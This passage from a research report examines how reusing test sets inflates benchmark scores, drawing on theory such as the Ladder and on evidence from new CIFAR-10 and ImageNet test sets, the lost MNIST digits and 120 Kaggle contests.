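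A smaller step gives a more precise record but allows more updates. With the best step size, the error in the published record is at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). For k = 10,000 submissions and n = 50,000 test examples, Blum and Hardt's full formula gives a margin of about 10 points. This is much worse than the 1.1 points for fixed models, but publishing every score gave no guarantee. They also prove that no method can get the error below the order of √(log k/n), and they leave open the gap between the two rates.

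The Ladder also has a version that sets its own step size, because organisers may not know which one to choose. This version updates the record when the improvement is larger than s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the difference between the two models' errors, example by example. In a test on a simulated leaderboard with 4,000 labels, a form of the majority-vote attack was adapted to the Ladder, and the published score was off by no more than one would expect from the luckiest of k random sheets. When 1,785 real submissions to a photo-quality contest on Kaggle were replayed, the Ladder's ranking was very close to the original, and the few changes in the top ten were too small to be statistically significant.

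The guarantee assumes that each contestant has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test examples needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, reveal even less than the Ladder, returning only one bit that indicates whether a model beat the record. With 5,000 test examples, and at most 50 submissions and seven records, their guaranteed margin is 2.4 points for the first record and 4.7 for the seventh.

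### What the bounds predict about ordinary researchers

The upper bounds guarantee that if a test set is large enough for its number of users and the detail of their feedback, no strategy can make its scores mislead by more than the stated margin. Organisers who expect people to game a leaderboard therefore have good reason to rely on these bounds.

The attacks and lower bounds show only that some strategy does harm. On a yes-or-no test with 50,000 questions, the majority-vote attacker would gain about 14 points from 10,000 submissions, while 10,000 models fixed in advance would all score within 1.1 points of their true accuracy. We can't tell from theory alone where ordinary research falls between these cases. The attacker submits answer sheets that differ only by chance and uses every small difference in their scores. Researchers mostly submit models that they expect to be better, and changing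 a model's architecture gives them little control over its individual test answers. They may also ignore small differences in scores, in which case they behave much like the Ladder, though *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows that this protects less when a leaderboard ranks models on several criteria.

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* found little sign of substantial overfitting in over a hundred Kaggle competitions, which doesn't contradict the theory. If a field has adapted strongly to a test set, the theory implies that, other things being equal, scores on a fresh test set should drop more for later models than for earlier ones, because the later models' designers had more test scores to learn from.

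## What happened when new test sets were built for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet?

By 2018, researchers had been choosing models by their scores on the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images for most of a decade. In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected about 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and tested 30 existing models on them. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), they expanded the CIFAR-10 test to 34 models, then collected 10,000 new images for ImageNet and tested more than 60 models on those. Nearly all the models scored much lower on the new images, but their ranking stayed almost the same.

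### Copying the original collections

The new images had to be of the same kind as the old ones. CIFAR-10's images came from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million small pictures that search engines had returned for about 75,000 keywords. The mix of keywords matters because a class can have an unexpected makeup. The most common keyword in the airplane class, for example, is "stealth bomber". Recht and colleagues traced every CIFAR-10 image back to its keyword and took the 25 most common keywords in each class, which cover over 95% of the dataset. They then drew new images in the same proportions.

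They also copied the original team's division of labour. One of them took the role of the students who had been paid to pick out images, and selected about 9,000 candidates using the original instructions. Another took the role of the researchers who had checked the students' work, and removed unclear images. They also discarded near-copies of existing CIFAR-10 images. They ran no model on the new images until the collection was complete, so the models' mistakes could not influence which images were chosen.

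For ImageNet, Recht and colleagues modeled their new test set on the validation split, because most papers tune models and report results on it. Its images come almost entirely from the photo-sharing site Flickr. They searched Flickr for each of the 1,000 classes, mostly for photos from the year after the ImageNet team's last data release in July 2012. They sorted the results by upload date because Flickr's relevance ranking might use a model trained on ImageNet. This gave them 208,145 candidate images.

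Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, then looked at grids of 48 images and marked those that showed a given class. At least ten workers saw each image. An image's selection frequency is the share of these workers who marked it, a rough measure of how easily people recognise the object. Recht and colleagues included some original validation images in the grids to estimate the spread of selection frequencies in each original class. They picked ten new images per class to match that spread and removed wrongly labelled ones by hand.

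### Lower scores in nearly the same order

Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. The best ImageNet model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%. When allowed five guesses per image, as in the ImageNet contest, it dropped from 96% to 90%, a loss equal to about five years of progress.

A straight line describes the relation between old and new scores well. With accuracies in per cent, the fits are

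CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

The 95% confidence intervals for the slopes are 1.63 to 1.76 for CIFAR-10 and 1.07 to 1.19 for ImageNet. So a model that scored one point higher on the original CIFAR-10 test typically scored about 1.7 points higher on the new one.

No CIFAR-10 model moved more than four places in the ranking, and the leader stayed first. Some very small gains carried over to the new test set. Cutout, a technique that hides part of each training image, had raised one network's original score by only about 0.1 points, but it raised the new score by about 1.5. A network designed by automated architecture search did no worse than its rivals, losing 6.6 points on CIFAR-10, close to what the line predicts.

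All the deep networks came from published code, which makes this a favourable sample. Researchers are less likely to share and reuse a method if nobody can reproduce its gain, so such methods were less likely to end up in the study. The results therefore describe the methods that the field kept, and a random sample of published claims might have done worse.

### Why a large drop need not mean overfitting

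Recht and colleagues split each model's drop into three parts. In terms of accuracy,

original score − new score = (original score − true accuracy on the original kind of image) + (true accuracy on the original kind − true accuracy on the new kind) + (true accuracy on the new kind − new score).

The first bracket measures adaptive overfitting, the second distribution shift, and the third chance. Chance can't explain much of the difference, since with 10,000 new images the 95% margin of error is at most one percentage point. Results from a single model can't separate overfitting from shift, because nobody knows the model's true accuracy on the original distribution of images, but comparing many models helps.

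Better models generally came later, so any overfitting that had built up should flatten the line relating new scores to original ones. If 0.3 of every extra point on the original test came from overfitting, scores on new images of the same kind would rise by only 0.7 points, giving a slope of 0.7. If all of the gain came from overfitting, new scores would stop rising and the slope would be zero. Harder images would lower every model's score, but better models would still do better on them. A large drop with a slope of one or more therefore suggests that the new images are harder and that overfitting has not been building up.

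This argument doesn't rule out overfitting that lowered every model's score by the same amount, as Recht and colleagues acknowledge. One of their checks makes that unlikely on CIFAR-10. They divided the training set into fifths. For each fifth, they retrained three models on the other four plus the official test set, then scored them on the fifth left out. If designers had fitted their choices to the official test images, these scores should have been lower than the official ones. They were about the same or slightly higher. A VGG network, a standard image model, scored between 93.5% and 94.0%, compared with 93.6% on the official test and 84.9% on the new images. The check isn't perfect, because designers may also have tuned on parts of the training set, but it is hard to see how overfitting to the test set could account for a drop of almost nine points.

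The exact size of the slope is weaker evidence about overfitting than it seems, because harder images alone can change it. If the new images doubled every model's error rate, the slope would be 2. Some overfitting could then lower it to 1.69, which would still look reassuring.

A simple model from the same study helps to deal with this. Each image has a difficulty τ and each classifier has a skill s, and the classifier gets the image right with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. If difficulty is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², the classifier's accuracy is

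Φ((s − μ) / √(1 + σ²)).

The inverse function Φ⁻¹ converts an accuracy to a scale with no ceiling at 100%. If the new images are harder on average but equally varied, every classifier should fall by the same distance on this scale. Recht and colleagues found that a straight line fitted their data better on this scale than on the ordinary one. The table shows some of their published scores converted to this scale.

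| Benchmark and model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Drop in points | New error rate ÷ old | Drop on the Φ⁻¹ scale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, random features | 83.3% | 67.9% | 15.4 | 1.9 | 0.50 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 93.0% | 84.9% | 8.1 | 2.2 | 0.44 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 6.2 | 2.5 | 0.47 |
| CIFAR-10, best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 2.8 | 0.45 |
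| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 1.3 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 1.5 | 0.34 |
| ImageNet, best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 1.6 | 0.36 |

The better CIFAR-10 models lost fewer percentage points of accuracy, but their error rates grew by a larger factor, and the best model's error rate nearly tripled. On the Φ⁻¹ scale, the loss is roughly the same across models. The steep CIFAR-10 slope therefore seems to come mostly from the original scores being close to 100%, and it is weak evidence that later models are more robust. The CIFAR-10 results still show no sign that overfitting grew. On ImageNet, the loss on the Φ⁻¹ scale rises slightly with accuracy, but a slightly wider spread of difficulty among the new images would have the same effect.

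### What made the new images harder

The difference between the old and new CIFAR-10 test sets is hard to detect. Nine graduate students labelled the images that most models got wrong, about 5% of each set, and were 0.8 points more accurate on the new images. Recht and colleagues trained a network to tell new images from old ones, and it was right at most 53.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Retuning a VGG network's hyperparameters for the new images raised its score only from 85.3% to 85.8%.

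About 8% of the original test images were near-copies of training images, a mild form of contamination, and most models classified almost all of them correctly. The researchers calculated that this accounts for at most one percentage point of the drop.

On ImageNet, selection frequency had a large effect. Recht and colleagues built two more test sets from the same candidates, one using only images that at least 70% of workers had marked and the other using the ten images in each class that the most workers had marked. They measured an average selection frequency of 0.71 for the original validation images.

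| New ImageNet test set | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy, in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matched to the original images | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| At least 0.7 for every image | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| Ten most-marked images per class | 0.93 | +2.1 |

All three sets have hand-checked labels, yet the average score varies by 14 points depending on which set is used. That is about the full range of scores among the convolutional networks that came after AlexNet, which began the deep learning boom in 2012. So the size of a drop on a new test set is weak evidence of overfitting unless the difficulty of the images is tightly controlled.

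The matched set was supposed to provide that control. Its average selection frequency was slightly higher than the original's, so its images should have been a little easier, but the models scored almost 12 points lower on it.

### A bias in the replication

In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) traced most of this loss to the matching step. With only about ten workers per image, a measured selection frequency is noisy. If seven of ten workers mark an image, the true share of all workers who would mark it might be 60% or 80%. The Flickr candidates had not yet been filtered and included many poor images, so their measured frequencies were more likely to be too high. The ImageNet images had passed a filter years earlier, so theirs were more likely to be too low. Pairing images with equal measured frequencies therefore paired original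 images with new ones that were harder to recognise.

Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching coins by their flip records. Suppose someone flips every coin in a pile of two-headed coins and a pile of ordinary ones ten times, then discards every ordinary coin that landed tails at least once. The remaining ordinary coins have the same record as the two-headed coins, but they will average five heads in the next ten flips. The same selection on noise makes the best of N equally good models look better than it is.

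They also calculated the size of the bias in a simplified case. It assumes that the candidates' true selection frequencies follow a Beta(α, β) distribution, a common model for quantities between 0 and 1, and that those of the original images follow Beta(α + 1, β). If n workers judge each image, a share n / (n + α + β) of the matched set is distributed like the original images, and the rest like the unfiltered candidates. With α = β = 2 and ten workers, 29% of the new set is like the unfiltered candidates. The new set's true average frequency is then 0.57, although its measured average is 0.60, the same as the original images' average. More workers would reduce the bias, but no finite number would remove it.

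Engstrom and colleagues then had 40 new workers judge each image. The original images now averaged 85.2% and the new ones 80.7%, so the new set went from appearing two points ahead to being more than four points behind. Both averages were higher than before, probably because the team paid the workers better and screened them. To rule out the change in pay and screening as the cause, the team went back to the earlier raw data and repeated the matching with only five workers per image. The accuracy drop grew from 12 to 14 points, as it should if noise was to blame.

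Next they estimated how the models would have scored if the new images had matched the originals. Reweighting by the new measurements cut the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Measurements from forty workers still contain some noise, and a standard correction that leaves out one worker at a time reduced the drop to 4.6 points. A fuller statistical model of the noise gave 3.6 ± 1.5 points. The slope fell from 1.13 ± 0.05 to 1.01 ± 0.09.

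This reanalysis explains about 70% of the drop on ImageNet without overfitting. But the slope is no longer clearly above one, so it is weaker evidence against overfitting than before. If harder images had no effect of their own on the slope, then at the lower end of the interval, 0.92, overfitting could account for 8% of each gain, or about two of the 26 points that separate AlexNet from the best model.

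The remaining 3.6 points could come from overfitting, some other shift, or noise that the statistical model leaves out, such as differences in how strict the workers were. Engstrom and colleagues could not determine how much each contributed, because the true accuracy on the original kind of image is still unknown.

### The lost MNIST digits

A cleaner test requires unused images from the original collection. One such set exists for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits from 1994. Its creators prepared 60,000 test digits but released only 10,000, and the rest went missing. In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) rebuilt the missing digits from the archive that the creators had used. Part of the original procedure was lost, so they processed the training digits and adjusted their own method until the results nearly matched the official ones.

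The reconstruction made almost no difference to error rates. A small neural network got 0.82% of the official test digits wrong and 0.81% of the rebuilt copies of the same digits. On the 50,000 lost digits, its error rate was 1.08%. Other methods' error rates rose by about 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points on the lost digits, and the methods ranked in nearly the same order as on the official test. The best model on the official test, with an error rate of 0.24%, was also the best on the lost digits, at 0.32%.

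Yadav and Bottou conclude that reusing the test set had inflated scores far less than people feared. But the best model made a third more mistakes on the lost digits than on the official test digits. Some of the increase may come from distribution shift. Half of the official test digits were written by 48 employees of the US Census Bureau and are unusually clean, while the lost digits include many other writers. Nearest neighbours, a method that copies the labels of the most similar training digits and has very little to tune, also did slightly worse on the lost digits, though by less than the margin of error.

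### New labels for the same images

A new test set that copies the original labelling process also copies its faults. ImageNet gives each image one label even if it shows several objects, and the original annotators judged one proposed label at a time, so a feather boa could be accepted as a quill. In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) kept the 50,000 validation images but revised their labels. They collected label suggestions from six models and kept the original label wherever all six agreed with it. For the other 24,889 images, five people judged each suggestion. A prediction then counted as correct if it matched any accepted label.

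Among the less accurate half of the models tested, each one-point gain in accuracy on the original labels came with a 0.86-point gain on the new ones. Among the more accurate half, it came with a gain of only 0.51 points. Recht and colleagues had looked for diminishing returns like these and not found them. Part of the change may be another ceiling effect, since the best models made fewer errors on the new labels than on the old ones and had less room to improve.

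The results for single classes are more convincing. Most photos in the "desktop computer" class also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, all of which are ImageNet classes too. A model that chose at random among the correct labels would match the original label about 30% of the time. Two of the strongest models matched it 71% of the time, so they must have learned which object tends to be the labeled one in ImageNet. The older VGG16 network had learned this too, matching the original label 60% of the time.

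As with the language benchmark SNLI, the problem is construct validity more than adaptive overfitting. The training and test images were labelled in similar ways, so models can learn the labellers' habits during training (the inner loop), and researchers then favour the models that learn them best (the outer loop). Those models would probably also score better on Recht and colleagues' new ImageNet images.

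A larger relabelling effort supports the same conclusion. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) judge about 12% of the original validation labels to be wrong and find that a third of the images deserve more than one label. With the new labels, conventional supervised models gained at most 1.2 points, while language models that accept images gained 5 to 6. One likely reason is that the supervised models had learned ImageNet's labelling habits and were already getting credit for them. Volkov and colleagues also found that test sets derived from ImageNet inherit its faults.

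### Do the methods work on other classes?

All these studies tested models on the classes they had learned in training. Salaudeen and Hardt built ImageNot, a dataset with different classes, and retrained the methods on it from scratch. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, Salaudeen and Hardt compared six well-known methods that had each improved results on ImageNet and found similar gains on ImageNot. Retraining tests the method rather than one set of learned parameters. If designers had merely fitted their architectures to ImageNet's images and classes, the gains should have shrunk.

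The six methods are a small, favourable sample. They are famous partly because other researchers used them successfully on other problems, so improvements from ordinary papers might not transfer as well.

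## Did Kaggle contestants overfit their public leaderboards?

The new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet were made years after the originals, and nobody could match the old images exactly. Kaggle contests avoid this problem because the organisers set aside a fresh test set before the contest begins. In most large contests, scores on the fresh set were very close to scores on the set contestants used for feedback.

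### Two leaderboards from one test set

In a typical contest, Kaggle gives contestants a labelled training set and an unlabelled test set. It divides the test set into a public part and a private part, shuffled together so that contestants shouldn't know which examples are in which part. Contestants submit predictions for every example. Kaggle scores both parts but shows only the public score, which appears on a leaderboard throughout the contest. After the deadline it reveals the private scores, which decide who wins. *Analysis of the Human Protein Atlas Image Classification competition* describes a contest with 29% of the test set in the public part and 71% in the private part.

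The public part works like a benchmark that a whole field reuses, and the private part like a fresh test set. When the two parts come from one random split, they contain the same kind of examples, so a gap between their scores must come from overfitting or chance, whereas Recht and colleagues also had to allow for distribution shift.

Kaggle is also a demanding test, because contestants compete for prizes and can keep revising their models in response to the public score. Kaggle limits how often they can submit, and two cancer contests allowed each team two submissions a day. Even so, the Home Credit Default Risk contest received 132,097 submissions, which Kaggle scored on only 9,749 public examples. Blum and Hardt mention numerous posts on Kaggle's forums about public scores that turned out to be inflated.

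### How far apart chance alone puts the scores

Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 90%, and the contest has 1,000 public and 10,000 private examples. The public score has a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or 0.95 percentage points, and the private score has one of 0.30 points. The standard deviation of the difference is

√(0.95² + 0.30²) ≈ 1.0 point.

So even without overfitting, about a third of such models would have public and private scores that differ by more than one point, and one in twenty by more than two. Nearly all of this noise comes from the smaller public set, so adding private examples would barely reduce it.

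Averaging over many submissions doesn't remove the noise either, because every submission in a contest is scored on the same split. If the public part happens to contain harder examples, most submissions will score lower on it.

The public leader's score is also likely to be too high. If the leader is the best of 100 equally accurate models with independent errors, the excess here is about 2.4 points. When many contestants have similar scores, small random differences can move them far up or down the ranking. A leader's fall is therefore weak evidence that anyone adapted to the public examples.

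### The results from 120 contests

In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Rebecca Roelofs, Sara Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared public and private scores in 120 classification contests. Each contest had at least 1,000 submissions, and together they had about 1.5 million. Accuracy was the score in 34 contests and AUC in 40. AUC measures how well a model ranks positive examples above negative ones, with 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing. Another 17 contests scored ranked lists, such as recommendations, and 29 used versions of log loss, which heavily penalises confident mistakes.

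"A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning" plots every submission's private score against its public score for each contest. In 33 of the 34 contests scored by accuracy, the fitted line was close to the diagonal, where the two scores are equal. Widespread overfitting would have made private scores level off while public scores kept rising. In most of these contests, the average gap between the scores was within two points, and it was about as likely to be negative as positive. Results were similar for the other metrics.

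Roelofs and colleagues then looked at the top 10% of submissions by public score, where overfitting should be worst. In the Allstate Purchase Prediction Challenge, private accuracy was about one point lower than public accuracy. If the split was random, chance is unlikely to explain this, because the standard deviation of the difference is only about a quarter of a point with almost 200,000 test examples and an accuracy of around 55%. In the TensorFlow Speech Recognition Challenge, the gap was about as large, but the private scores were higher, which overfitting to the public examples would not cause.

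They also tested whether random splitting could explain the gaps in accuracy. For each submission, they kept the total number of mistakes fixed and imagined dividing the test examples at random into public and private parts of the original sizes. The p-value is the probability that such a split would produce a gap at least as large as the real one. If chance alone caused the gaps, about 5% of p-values would be below 0.05, 10% below 0.1, and so on.

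Of the four accuracy contests with the most submissions, only "Can we predict voting outcomes?" roughly fitted this pattern across all its submissions. The other three had too many small p-values. These were most common among the top 10% and least common among teams' first submissions, as we would expect if contestants had adapted to the public scores. But choosing the top 10% by public score also selects for luck, and in a very large test set even tiny gaps are statistically significant. The voting contest's fit may not mean much either, because the paper gives the size of that contest's test set as almost 500,000 examples in one place and 1,392 in another. If the smaller figure is right, the statistical test could easily miss a one-point gap.

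Roelofs and colleagues concluded that there were "little to no signs of adaptive overfitting". NeurIPS (2019), the conference that accepted the paper, published online the comments of a reviewer who suggested it would be more precise to conclude that there was strong evidence of overfitting, but only to a mild extent. The p-values support the reviewer's wording.

### The exceptions

In 19 of the 120 contests, the public and private scores clearly disagreed or their plot looked unusual. Roelofs and colleagues searched the contest pages and forums for causes, and found that most of these contests had a very small test set or a split that wasn't random.

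| Contest | Public examples | Private examples | How the organisers split the test set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TAU Robot Surface Detection | 852 | 853 | Not random: by segments of a time series |
| Decoding the Human Brain | 1,745 | 2,313 | Not random: by person, with seven people in all |
| PadhAI Text – Non Text, Level 2 | 90 | 210 | No fault reported, but small |
| 1st ML month with KaKR | 209 | 209 | No fault reported, but small |
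| Prediction Reviews Sentiment Analysis (Light) | 400 | 100 | No fault reported, but small |
| Connectomics | 75,742 | 75,743 | In separate files, so contestants knew the split |
| KDD Cup 2014 (DonorsChoose.org) | 11,193 | 33,579 | Not random: probably by date |
| MLSP 2014 Schizophrenia | 0 listed | 119,749 | Not random: by person, with 58 people in all |
| BCI Challenge | 680 | 2,721 | Not random: by person, with ten people in all |
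| TalkingData AdTracking Fraud | 3,382,284 | 15,408,185 | Unclear: a second test set came out by accident |
| Microsoft Malware Prediction | 4,947,549 | 2,905,704 | Not random: extreme cases only in the private part |
| KDD Cup 2012, Track 1 | 710,267 | 629,860 | Not random: by time, and contestants knew the split |
| Event Recommendation Engine | 10,238 | 10,238 | In stages, so contestants knew the split |
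| KDD Cup 2013, Track 1 | 2,244 | 2,244 | In stages, so contestants knew the split |
| Closed Questions on Stack Overflow | 0 | 81,686 | No split: both leaderboards were identical |
| Nature Conservancy Fisheries | 1,132 | 13,021 | In two stages |
| Intel & MobileODT Cervical Cancer | 589 | 3,943 | In two stages |
| Personalized Medicine | 2,267 | 3,401 | In two stages, after a team found the first labels online |
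| Data Science Bowl 2017 | 198 patients | Not given | In two stages, with different kinds of data |

Chance could explain much of the gap between public and private scores in the small contests. For a model with 80% accuracy, the standard deviation of that gap would be about four percentage points in the KaKR contest and five in the PadhAI one. The average gap in the small contests scored on accuracy also shrank among the very best submissions, where adaptive overfitting should have made it larger. Roelofs and colleagues tentatively suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum for protection against adaptive overfitting.

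One weakness is that the researchers looked for faults after seeing which contests had gaps, and did not examine the others as closely. A contest with only 50 public and 50 private examples did not have a large gap, so a small test set doesn't always produce one.

Another NeurIPS reviewer objected to setting aside the non-random splits. In the brain-decoding contest, for example, splitting by person tests whether a model works on new people, as it would need to in practice. A random split would have put the same people in both sets and made the model look better than it was. In the reviewer's experience, adaptive overfitting is especially troublesome when the two sets are similar but not quite the same. The Kaggle study therefore excludes some of the situations that matter most.

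The M5 Forecasting contest illustrates the reviewer's point. Contestants predicted Walmart sales, with an earlier period for the public score and a later one for the private score. Bönisch and Losaria (2025), in *Kaggle Chronicles*, report that many top teams improved their public scores by multiplying their forecasts by a factor such as 1.02 or 1.05. They assumed that sales would rise in June, as in earlier years. When sales didn't rise in June 2016, some of the public top 100 dropped far down the ranking. The teams had tuned to a pattern in the public period that didn't hold in the private one. The 2019 study covered only classification, so it didn't include forecasting contests like this one.

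Even a random split gives unreliable scores if the test set is tiny. Elhalawani, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Learning Applications in Head and Neck Radiation Oncology*, report on two contests with 165 test patients, whom Kaggle divided at random into halves of about 80. The contests used AUC, but if they had used accuracy, the difference between the public and private scores of a model with 80% accuracy would have had a standard deviation of about six points. A small public part can also be easier to exploit. *Reproducible Machine Learning Methods for Lung Cancer Detection Using Computed Tomography Images* describes how a participant in the 2017 Data Science Bowl worked out every public label from the five-digit scores.

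### Accurate scores, uncertain winners

Even a small gap between public and private scores can be larger than the differences between the best entries. *Machine learning for medical imaging* (Varoquaux and Cheplygina, 2022) studied eight Kaggle contests on medical images. It compared the winner's lead over the entry at the top-10% mark with the spread of the differences between public and private scores. In five contests the spread was larger than the lead, so the apparent progress within the top 10% could have been noise. In a sixth, on marking collapsed lungs in scans, scores fell from the public to the private set by more than the winner's lead. Only the other two contests showed a clear improvement at the top.

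These results are compatible with the 2019 study, which tested whether scores were greatly inflated in absolute terms. A one-point gap can determine who wins the prize even though it hardly changes our estimate of how well a model works.

More recent Kaggle data still show gaps between public and private scores, but the cause is less clear. In a report that is not peer-reviewed, Bönisch and Losaria used data up to June 2025 to measure the average absolute difference between the two scores as a share of the range of public scores. It was usually 5–10%. Because they ignored the direction of the difference and didn't subtract the amount expected by chance, this figure mixes overfitting with noise and distribution shift. *MLE-bench* (2024), which tests AI agents on past Kaggle contests, reports that submissions sometimes overfitted the public leaderboard, so it compares agents with the private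 one.

A contest run by the drug company Novartis gave a more favourable result. *Predicting drug approvals* reports that the contest received about 3,000 submissions and that each team's best public and private scores were nearly equal. But the private scores used the complete test set, including the public part, which would make any overfitting look smaller.

### Do the results apply to AI laboratories?

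Kaggle contestants knew that a hidden test would decide the prize. Someone who fitted the noise in the public scores could lead for weeks and still win nothing. In the cancer contests, each team had to choose two final submissions without seeing their private scores, so it had reason to pick models it expected to work on new patients. In M5, models chosen by cross-validation on the training data held up better than models that used a multiplier. A company that announces a record on a published benchmark usually faces no such final test.

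This difference weakens the inference from Kaggle to laboratories, but the evidence is still relevant. The 2019 study included every submission made before the deadline, presumably including many experiments that contestants never intended as final entries. If ordinary use of feedback quickly caused severe overfitting, the submissions with the highest public scores should have shown it. But contestants who expect a private test may pay less attention to small public gains throughout the contest. Measuring how much this matters would require comparing similar contests with and without a private test.

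Kaggle also prevents contamination and selective reporting by withholding the test labels and recording every submission, so the study provides little evidence about how these problems affect published benchmarks. And Kaggle contests end, whereas researchers can tune models on a published benchmark for years.

Most current language benchmarks are public. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 and found only four with private test data. Those four were just as likely as the public ones to reach the point where the best models' scores were too close to tell apart. Four cases are weak evidence, and reaching that point isn't direct evidence of overfitting, since models can also reach it by mastering the task.

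Kaggle's private leaderboard keeps its scores secret until the contest is over, so a benchmark that hides only its questions doesn't give the same protection. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) relays a warning from the organisers of ARC Prize, a contest of abstract puzzles, who by 2024 had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks. Contestants could learn from those scores, so the hidden tasks worked more like a Kaggle public leaderboard. Even if the 10,000 models had been fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality would give a margin of about 25 points with 100 tasks, compared with 1.1 points for ImageNet's 50,000 images. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) adds that companies can try many versions of a model on a closed benchmark and publish only the favourable results.

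*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) proposes a closer equivalent for coding benchmarks, which it calls a private mirror. The benchmark's builders would use the original collection procedure to create tasks that they never release, then compare each model's scores on the public and private tasks. But if they build the mirror after the public set, it may differ in difficulty, as the new ImageNet images did. They could avoid most of this problem by collecting all the tasks at once, splitting them at random, and keeping one part unused until the final comparison.

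## Why has test-set reuse done less damage than theory allows?

The majority-vote attack shows that reusing a test set can inflate scores by many points, but the ImageNet and Kaggle studies found much less inflation. Researchers have proposed several explanations, and Mania and colleagues expect the full answer to combine them. However, some explain much less than others, and one may fail when a benchmark has more than one score.

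### Models that make the same mistakes

Mania and colleagues argue that a thousand submissions carry the overfitting risk of far fewer independent ones because the models resemble one another. They compared all 2,145 pairs of 66 ImageNet models and found that the two models in a pair were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, on average. If the models had made their mistakes independently, their accuracies would have implied 62%. The 66 models were all correct on 27.8% of the images and all wrong on 4.7%.

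If a test set happens to contain many images that suit one model, it probably suits similar models too. The union bound does not account for this overlap, so Mania and colleagues corrected for it. When models agree 85% of the time, the corrected guarantee for ImageNet at a margin of one point covers about four times the earlier limit of 257,397 models.

The margin of error depends on the logarithm of the number of models, so for a fixed number of models, the fourfold gain shrinks the margin by only about 4%. The gain is much larger under the stronger assumption that every model gets a set of easy images right and the models err independently on the rest. The guarantee then covers about 100 million models. Real ImageNet models don't quite fit this assumption, because they also tend to agree on the harder images. Mania and colleagues think this agreement probably raises the true limit further.

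The same pattern appeared in automated searches on CIFAR-10. Twenty random configurations from a run of DARTS, an architecture search method, had an average accuracy of 96.8%. Pairs of them agreed on 97.5% of images, whereas models making independent mistakes would agree on about 94%. The extra agreement raised the number of models the guarantee covers about tenfold.

All these guarantees apply to models fixed in advance, so they don't explain why adaptive choices did so little harm. For adaptive choices, Mania and colleagues prove a better margin only if every model the researcher could have built, whatever scores came back, closely resembles one of a much smaller set. With 100 submissions and 50,000 images, one version of their theorem requires 98.5% agreement and gives a margin of 9.5 points, while the ordinary bound gives 10. Nobody can check the condition directly, because researchers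 never built most of those models.

### Many possible answers

The majority-vote attack works well on yes-or-no questions because a contestant who learns that one answer is probably wrong also learns that the other is probably right. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so ruling out one label leaves 999. Scores on random answer sheets also carry less information because they vary less. On 50,000 yes-or-no questions, a random sheet gets about 25,000 right, with a standard deviation of 112. With 1,000 equally common classes, it gets about 50 right, with a standard deviation of 7.

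Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, proved that this limits every possible attack by someone who starts with no knowledge of the labels. With n test examples, m classes and k submissions, the attacker's gain over guessing is at most on the order of the larger of

√(k log n / (nm)) and k log n / n.

While the first term is larger, the same gain takes about m times as many submissions as the formula gives for m = 1. The efficient attack by Feldman and colleagues needed roughly m² times as many. *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries* (Acharya and Suresh, 2019) closed this gap with an efficient attack that matches the upper bound up to logarithmic factors. In its simplest version, the attacker makes one submission that labels every example "1". If at least 1/m of the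 labels are right, the attacker submits them again as the final entry, and otherwise labels everything "2". With more submissions, the attacker splits the examples into groups and does much the same for each.

Having many classes protects most when there are few submissions. Once the number of submissions k exceeds roughly n/m, which is only 50 for ImageNet, the second term dominates and the number of classes hardly matters.

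A real researcher also starts with a good model, which removes much of the uncertainty about the labels. Feldman and colleagues tested this on ImageNet by measuring how much an attacker with 5,200 submissions could raise the score of a network that was 75.1% accurate.

| How the attacker used the network | Average gain in points |
| --- | --- |
| Its probabilities for all 1,000 classes | 0.42 |
| The same, changing only the 10,000 least confident answers | 1.44 |
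| Only its top two guesses for those 10,000 images | 3.0 |

The best attack turns a 1,000-class problem into a two-class one and gains three points. The majority-vote attack would gain about 10 points from 5,200 submissions on 50,000 yes-or-no questions. The extra classes therefore limit the gain, but three points is still far more than many record-setting margins. Feldman and colleagues suspect that a well-intentioned researcher is unlikely to carry out such an elaborate attack by accident.

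The number of classes can't explain the Kaggle results, though. Contests scored by AUC, which involves only positive and negative examples, showed about as little overfitting as the others.

### Researchers who ignore or forget scores

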